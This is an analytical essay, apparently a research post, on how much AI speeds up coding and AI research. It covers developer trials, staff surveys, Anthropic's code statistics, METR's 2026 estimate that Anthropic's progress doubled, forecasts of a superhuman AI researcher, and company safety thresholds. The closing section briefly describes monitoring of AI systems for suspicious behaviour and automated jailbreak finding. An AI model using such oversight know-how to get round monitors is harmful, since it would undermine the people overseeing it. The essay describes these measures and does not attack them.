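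This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the tools have improved enormously. The developers' mistake still matters, because surveys depend on people judging their own speed-up correctly. In spring 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared such judgements with a measurement of the same people's work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The last column below converts the change in time into a speed:

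| Group | Time per task with AI | Interval | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

METR thinks the real speed-ups were larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

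Holding back even a few such tasks can make the measured speed-up much smaller than the real one. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 hours with AI, and holds back one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The trial then measures a speed-up of 1.04x, but the speed-up over all ten tasks is 1.24x (88.4 hours instead of 110).

The trial had other problems. Some developers never finished some of the tasks they had to do without AI, so the averages may leave out the slowest work done by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

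### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. Asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, respondents gave a median answer of 3x. METR also asked about value in three ways, for example how long people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

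Both kinds of answer can be true, because people now use AI for quick jobs they would have skipped without it. Value matters more for AI research because it is closer to labour uplift.

The value figures may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. For two of them, it could see public results of the work, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

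On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. By these figures, the gain above 1x more than tripled in the first year but would grow by only half in the second. So the respondents expected a gradual rise, much slower than the one AI Futures Project assumes when it extrapolates coding uplift to the automated coder (AC).

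### Reports from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its own staff how much its models help them:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| General staff survey, 2025 | 132 | 1.5x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 1.25x (median) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | 4x (median) |

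AI Futures Project bases its doubling time for coding uplift on a rise from 1.25x to 4x, but those figures come from Anthropic surveys with different respondents and questions. In the general survey, Anthropic found staff used Claude in 60% of their work and reported being 50% more productive. If the series started from that 1.5x, the gain from AI would have grown sixfold (from 0.5 to 3) instead of twelvefold (from 0.25 to 3).

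AI Futures Project accepts that the staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this doesn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration has been growing. That is true if people always overstate the part above 1x by the same factor. If they overstate their whole output by a constant 25%, the 1.25x becomes 1x, meaning no help from AI, and the 4x becomes 3.2x. The growth rate then can't be calculated, because the gain started from zero. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points, so a true value near 1x in September 2025 is quite possible.

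The 130 respondents were supposed to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic suspects many didn't think carefully about this and expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of work would overstate the gain.

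Outside estimates are lower. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the labour uplift in AI research at 1.7x, according to AI Futures Project's August update. In February 2026, the 16 users of Opus 4.6 reported a mean of 2.5x, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. He was probably describing the company's overall progress, which also depends on things that coding models don't speed up.

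### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa estimates a labour uplift of about 2.8x from the eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic since 2021–2024, rather than from how productive people feel. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, that other work goes no faster, and that researchers divide their time in the way that is best for their research. The result depends heavily on the share of time they previously spent coding, which Kwa puts at half. If that share had been a third, the same formula would give 8^(1/3), or 2x.

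How easily code can replace other work turns out to matter very little. Kwa tried different elasticities of substitution and calculated what each would imply:

| Elasticity | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

At a low elasticity, researchers quickly have all the code they can use and move their time to other work, so they would produce eight times the code only if coding had become extremely fast. At a high elasticity, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. These two effects almost cancel out when the amount of code has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to eightfold.

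Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. The labour uplift is then between 2.3x and 2.7x for plausible settings.

Three things could bring the true figure below 2x. The first is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, the eightfold rise in code per person shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

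Much of the new code may be nearly useless, like the diagrams of task dependencies at METR. Researchers might reasonably write it anyway if it took almost no time, even if each line was worth only a twentieth as much as a line of their normal code.

People might also write more code because they enjoy it. The formula assumes they do so only when it is the best use of their time, but programming with AI can be more fun than planning an experiment or reading a colleague's results. Company policy and habit could have the same effect.

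Together, these problems could lower the estimated uplift even if none of them is extreme. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who disagrees with Kwa, suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for which Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6x. After considering the objections, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5x.

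### Anthropic's later figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given figures of 90% or more, but these included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects that when people talk about how much code an engineer writes, they don't usually count every line that was at all useful.

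By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to the filing for the company's stock-market listing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item about the filing, also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average.

With 45 times the code, Kwa's formula gives a labour uplift of 6.7x, but the result now depends on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 gives 3.7x and an elasticity of 2 gives 12x. The 45x figure is therefore much less informative than the 8x figure.

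Code not credited to Claude isn't necessarily written by people. If people had written that remaining tenth by hand, each engineer could have been typing over four times as much code as in 2024 (10% of 45 is 4.5). Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated files, and that its records miss some of Claude's work.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company outside the AI industry where AI came to write a similar share of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

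By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests, and the average developer submitted 44 a month, 2.1 times the 21 submitted in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers who started using AI with others whose use didn't change in the same months, and attribute a gain of about 1.5x to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once. Some of it may also come from AI, for instance from better models, so the effect of AI could be between 1.5x and 2.1x.

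The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, although this measure misses code that works but is hard to maintain.

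Review became a bottleneck because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped mostly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. If the company had kept its old standard of review, it would probably have missed its target or needed many more reviewers. Anthropic has had the same bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change there.

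### From code to finished software

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed software further towards its users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they use data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They compare each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. With autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, output rose as follows:

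| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the software is ready. This is the weak-link effect behind Amdahl's law. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. If the two are weighted equally, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by just 26% if human effort there stayed the same. If developers could move all the time they saved on coding into that stage, its output could rise about 2.5-fold.

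The effect on users was smaller still. The number of new apps in the big app stores rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

The table also gives reason for caution about Kwa's method. For 17.3 times the lines of code, the formula gives a labour uplift of 4.2x, but these developers released only 1.3 times as much software. This doesn't refute Kwa's estimate, because Anthropic's researchers have different jobs and much useful research code is never released. But it does show that lines of code can increase much more than the results people want.

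The two studies are compatible even though pull requests doubled in one and releases rose by only 30% in the other. Pull requests come fairly early in the development process, and they rose on GitHub too, by a factor of 2.5. The study by He and colleagues doesn't measure how much the company's customers gained from the additional changes.

### Signs of a jump

None of these studies shows a point at which AI suddenly made people much more productive. At the software company, developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. AI users didn't clearly pull ahead of their colleagues after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. That evidence is weak, because few developers worked without AI by then, and a new model could have helped everyone at once. On GitHub, the gains did follow the release dates of major models.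 Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had agents working alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone, so no single step dwarfed the others.

Anthropic's code figures come closest to showing a jump. Extending the trend that Kwa used gives a little over 10 times the old amount of code at the end of June 2026, but the average for the next three months was over 45 times. A much better model could explain the gap, and so could a change in which code or employees Anthropic counts. The difference in the baseline can't explain it, since code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Even a real jump in code might have had little effect on research if most of the additional code had little value.

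The measures have also changed too often for their results to form one curve. Anthropic's published figures have gone from staff estimates to lines merged per contributor and then to the share of research that Claude leads. METR had to redesign its trial because too few developers would work without AI. If different measures give 1.2x one year and 4x the next, most of the apparent growth may come from the change in measure. The choice of measure could also hide a real threshold. If an AI had just become able to replace a programmer, the number of releases might barely change while people still reviewed its work.

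Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish its newest measures regularly. If it keeps the definitions fixed, outsiders will at least be able to tell whether the same quantity is growing steadily or has jumped.

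## The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

Studies of programmers can show that AI saves people time without showing that AI itself is improving faster. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up. No company had announced a superhuman coder (SC) or an automated coder (AC) by then.

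### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a combined time equal to that of two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also mentions measurements from the main stages of training, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended heavily on figures the company supplied.

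METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

### The capability index

The published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The result depends on which models and methods the analysis uses:

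| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest internal models | about 1.7x |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the index | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

An acceleration of 1.9x means that Anthropic's models gained nearly as much in one year as they used to gain in two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the overall figure as the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR staff involved.

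The 1.4x figure casts doubt on the main estimate of 1.9x, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was already improving, which would make the 1.9x too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make it misleading to include their models.

The index also has general weaknesses. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic applied the index to Claude Mythos Preview, points out that most benchmarks were already too easy for that model, which makes its score less certain. Few models and tests appear in both the internal and the public data, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks can make the same model look stronger or weaker. The slope reflects the work that went into building a model, including any help from earlier AI, and not what the new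 model will contribute once researchers start using it.

Epoch AI traced an earlier speed-up in AI progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these came out in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes part of that speed-up, which makes a further doubling more impressive. But the earlier speed-up also shows that a new idea from human researchers can accelerate progress without help from AI.

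METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, the kind found in benchmarks, and says the link to wider abilities is uncertain. News reports were less careful. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and its summary did not mention the kind of task.

Revenue is a rough check on whether the models are also becoming useful faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The total sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of it, and Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year while OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold. Anthropic's own revenue growth shows no clear acceleration, at least up to that spring.

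### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the unusually large gain in Mythos Preview to advances by its human researchers.

This is a judgement about the speed-up as it stood in October 2026, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and several intermediate measures. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible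 interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In August, the company's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version, which Brinsa describes, gave a central estimate of just under 2x. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both organisations used much of the same data.

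METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life" hinting that such contributions might come soon. So the acceleration happened while people were still essential to the research. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

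### Working back to the researchers

A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Cotra treats AI capability as the product of training compute and software. Training compute grew no faster than before, so software has to account for the whole speed-up. If software used to provide two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total rate (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). If it provided half, it has to improve 3 times as fast. Because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

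The next step assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute have equal weight. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour if experiment compute keeps growing as it did before. To make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, AI has to make labour 4 to 9 times as productive.

The squaring also magnifies any error in the original measurement. With software at two thirds of progress, and AI as the only cause, METR's various figures lead to very different conclusions about labour:

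| Overall acceleration | Basis | Software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.45x | 2.1x |
| 1.4x | All developers' models | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 2x | METR's central judgement | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| 3x | High end of METR's judgement | 4x | 16x |

Kwa's July estimate, based on how much code Anthropic's staff produced, was about 2.5x. That would fit an overall acceleration of 1.4x quite well. It would fit 2x only if AI's help had more than doubled within a few months or if one of Cotra's assumptions were wrong.

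Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. Suppose research effort previously had to double every year to keep software progress steady. After four months at 2.5 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made ten months' worth of progress and be six months ahead. The next improvements would then take 1.41 times as much effort, and because effort grows only with the square root of labour, they would take twice as much labour. The required uplift would therefore rise from about 6x to about 12x.

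Cotra's own estimate is "maybe" 10x, with much more or much less also plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x for their internal models. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. In April, Greenblatt considered even 4x at Redwood Research very unlikely.

The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that AI drove the whole year's acceleration. After twelve months at 2.5 times the old pace, Anthropic would be 18 months ahead of the old trend and would need an uplift of about 50x to maintain that pace. Nobody has reported an uplift near that size. So AI's contribution probably came mostly in the later months, as METR also believes, or the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than in the example, or some other input was growing too.

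### More chips for research

The other input could be experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them.

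Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour K times as productive and each extra chip costs the same as the last, the company does best by increasing its experiment compute by a factor of K too. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI's help with the labour accounts for 55% of this speedup and the additional compute for 45%. When these shares are applied to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%. The remaining 20% comes from the other factors METR had in mind.

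This changes Cotra's result a great deal. If compute rises along with labour, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes a labour uplift of only 2.5x, which is what Kwa had estimated. For a company using only the chips it already has, with no additional experiment compute, the same uplift would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast.

Some remarks by Anthropic's staff support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes one researcher as saying they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another describes trying many more experiments at once, which requires chips.

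The weak point is the price of compute, because Anthropic has to buy the additional chips or take them from training and from paying customers, and each further chip may cost it more than the last. If so, Anthropic would expand its research compute by less, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. At that rate, under Greenblatt's rule, a company whose researchers became four times as productive would add only about 50% more compute. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the rule assumes, AI's share stays under 75% even when the marginal cost quadruples with every doubling.

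Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to keep 80% of the credit, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company constantly preoccupied with dividing up compute. The argument is fair, but it rests on incentives rather than measurement. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its experiment compute grew, and it is quite possible that the cost of compute rose steeply in a year when every AI company wanted more chips.

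The disagreement may be partly about what "due to AI" means. METR may have credited AI with the effect of the additional compute, reasoning that the extra chips would have been little use without AI to write the experiments. That would be a reasonable way to explain the past year, but it is less suitable for predicting whether progress could keep getting faster on a fixed stock of chips, with no additional compute.

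### Which part of the loop looks stronger

Davidson separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. One is that AI will take over AI research sooner than they had thought. The other is that progress will keep accelerating once it has. He considers the evidence strong for the first and moderate for the second. He examines the second by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

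He changed his mind most about the first stage. Anthropic's models advanced on the capability index by about two years of progress at the earlier rate, and the research labour they provided grew much more than he would have expected from a gain of that size.

Experiment compute could become a limit in the second stage. He made only a minor change there, because the doubling is evidence only against very severe limits. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, software progress can never exceed 2 times its old pace without more experiment compute, but Cotra's calculation requires 2.5 times. With an elasticity of 0.71, a labour uplift of about 11x would be enough to reach 2.5 times, and progress would still be capped at 5.7 times the old pace. Davidson already considered such ceilings more plausible. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also rose, even an elasticity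 of 0.5 remains possible.

Training compute also kept growing during the year, although no faster than before. Davidson considers it possible that many algorithmic improvements only work at larger scales. If so, freezing the stock of chips might slow progress in a way that no one could have observed while compute was still growing.

The third stage may be a little stronger than Davidson thought, because any part of the speed-up that did not come from additional effort must mean that the same effort now brings more progress. A sceptic who accepts that progress is faster, but denies that AI provided much additional labour, has to conclude either that improvements have become easier to find or that other inputs grew faster. If improvements have become easier to find, that would also strengthen the feedback loop. Tadepalli's reply offers the other explanation, that additional experiment compute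 would account for the pace without making any stage stronger.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way", and he is less confident than AI Futures Project that one will happen. He also notes that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster, even if progress did not keep accelerating afterwards.

### The revised forecasts

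In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the gain in the 1.9x figure. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup at least this large in November 2026 at under 4%. By their count, the estimate puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which reaches the same level around the time its superhuman coder arrives.

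Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier. The surprise also depends on METR's central figure. At the low end of METR's range, with 80% of the gain due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.24x, within the range Greenblatt expected.

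All the forecasters at AI Futures Project now think that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
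|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report, at a constant growth rate | Mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain the loop | During 2027 |
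| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The method based on uplift per index point starts from the observation that each point seems to increase AI's help by a larger factor than the one before. It gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI did hardly any of the work a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since.

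The methods share evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Most depend on METR's figure, the views of Anthropic's staff or Anthropic's measurements of Claude. If the company's models are better at benchmarks than at research, or its staff overrate the help they get, several of the dates move later together. But most of the simple methods assume no further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late.

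The February date needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues obtained it by keeping only the simulations that matched the measured speed-up. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Hardly any simulations matched, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and those that did had unusual parameter values that also produce very fast progress later. If the speed-up had a cause that the model leaves out, or came partly from chips that Anthropic moved into research, the remaining simulations match the measurement for the wrong reason. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly than in most simulations that had passed the first test.

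They then looked for the mistake in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations is that coding at Anthropic is already near the AC level.

### A steeper slope or the steep end

Coding near the AC level would explain the measurements well under favourable assumptions. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x requires software progress to be 2 to 2.4 times as fast, depending on whether software provides two thirds or half of all progress. Coding then has to be 14 to 24 times faster if it used to take half of research time, Cobb–Douglas describes how researchers use additional code, and Greenblatt's rule holds with compute on its old path. That range includes Kokotajlo's rough estimate of 20 for an AC.

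If code is a poor substitute for other work and compute for experiments strongly limits progress, even instant coding makes software progress only about 1.6 times as fast, so coding cannot fully explain the acceleration. AI would also have to be speeding up the rest of the research, or Anthropic would have to be running more experiments than its old growth in compute allowed.

The size of the labour uplift helps to decide between these explanations. With an elasticity of one third between coding and other work, even instant coding would make researchers at most 2.8 times as productive. That is enough if Tadepalli is right, because a labour uplift of about 2.5x and more chips would together account for the doubling. But it is far below Cotra's 10x, which would require coding to be 100 times faster even under Cobb–Douglas. If Cotra's figure is right, it is much more likely that AI is also doing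 a good deal of the planning and interpretation.

The acceleration could mean that AI has been helping more at every level of ability than forecasters assumed in their models. If so, companies get much of the benefit of automated coding well before they could do without their programmers. This reading fits METR's finding that AI still can't contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, and Davidson's view that each gain in ability now brings more labour than he expected.

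The acceleration could also mean that Anthropic has reached the part of the curve where each further task AI takes over frees up a large share of the remaining human time. The rise from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November, if both figures are right, is consistent with the start of this stage. AI's contribution would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months.

But research as a whole may not speed up sharply even when coding does. If researchers are already waiting for ideas and compute rather than code, producing code even faster will help them little, and Anthropic could pass the AC milestone without progressing much faster. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to get better at choosing experiments, or the company would have to keep adding chips.

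The evidence so far favours the steeper slope, mainly because people still do the most important parts of the work and a single year's measurements can't show that a feedback loop has started to sustain itself. The next few measurements should be more informative. If AI's contribution grows by the same factor as it did between May and November, the AI-driven speed-up will be about 3.5x in May 2027. If it grows by the same amount, the speed-up will be 2.2x. If most of the gain came from coding that now takes almost no time, the speed-up may stay close to 1.7x. Distinguishing between these cases will require harder benchmarks than Anthropic has now, and figures for its experiment compute, which it has not published.

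## Thresholds in company safety policies

Several AI companies have promised extra precautions once AI automates enough of their research. They have to decide when that point has come before anyone can tell whether automation is gradual or has a sharp threshold. They can define the point by a skill, such as the ability to replace a researcher, or by a rate, such as progress at twice the earlier pace. If automation is gradual, neither definition has an obvious cutoff.

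### The rules at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The 8 July version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways.

One test is whether Anthropic's models have the skill to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

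The other threshold is a rate test. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

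In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of software progress in one. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would take a labour uplift of about 7x if experiment compute stayed on its old path. Some readers of the February version thought that doubling researchers' productivity might be enough, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy in April to exclude that reading.

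The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels for AI that improves itself. AI reached "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reached "Critical" if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept that up for several months. "High" called for strong security, and at "Critical" OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Under the assumptions in Anthropic's example, making progress five times as fast takes a labour uplift of about 54x, so OpenAI's upper threshold was much higher than Anthropic's.

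OpenAI has acted on a threshold of this kind in cybersecurity. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), it paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the "critical" threshold. OpenAI could test cybersecurity skill on the model itself.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research and its effect on the pace of AI progress. The automation level covers AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The acceleration level covers AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. At either level, the framework calls for tighter security and for a review of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company. FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both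 levels as not reached, and estimates about a 30% chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

A superhuman coder (SC) would easily pass OpenAI's lower level. It would fail Anthropic's skill test, because it might still need people to choose the experiments. Whether it passed the rate test would depend on how much faster coding speeds up research. If software provides two thirds of progress, AI 2027's software progress multiplier of 5 makes overall progress 3.7 times as fast, well above the threshold. In the earlier pessimistic case, where instant coding makes software progress only 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, so Anthropic could fully automate its coding without meeting its own threshold.

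### What Anthropic has to do

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and goals, and published risk reports with outside review, but it does not list a pause.

Some of this work was finished or under way long before the company met the threshold, so less changed on the day than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic had launched its security projects by April. On 6 October it completed another item, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This was an automated way of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that was at least as good as all the outside hunters in its bounty programme combined.

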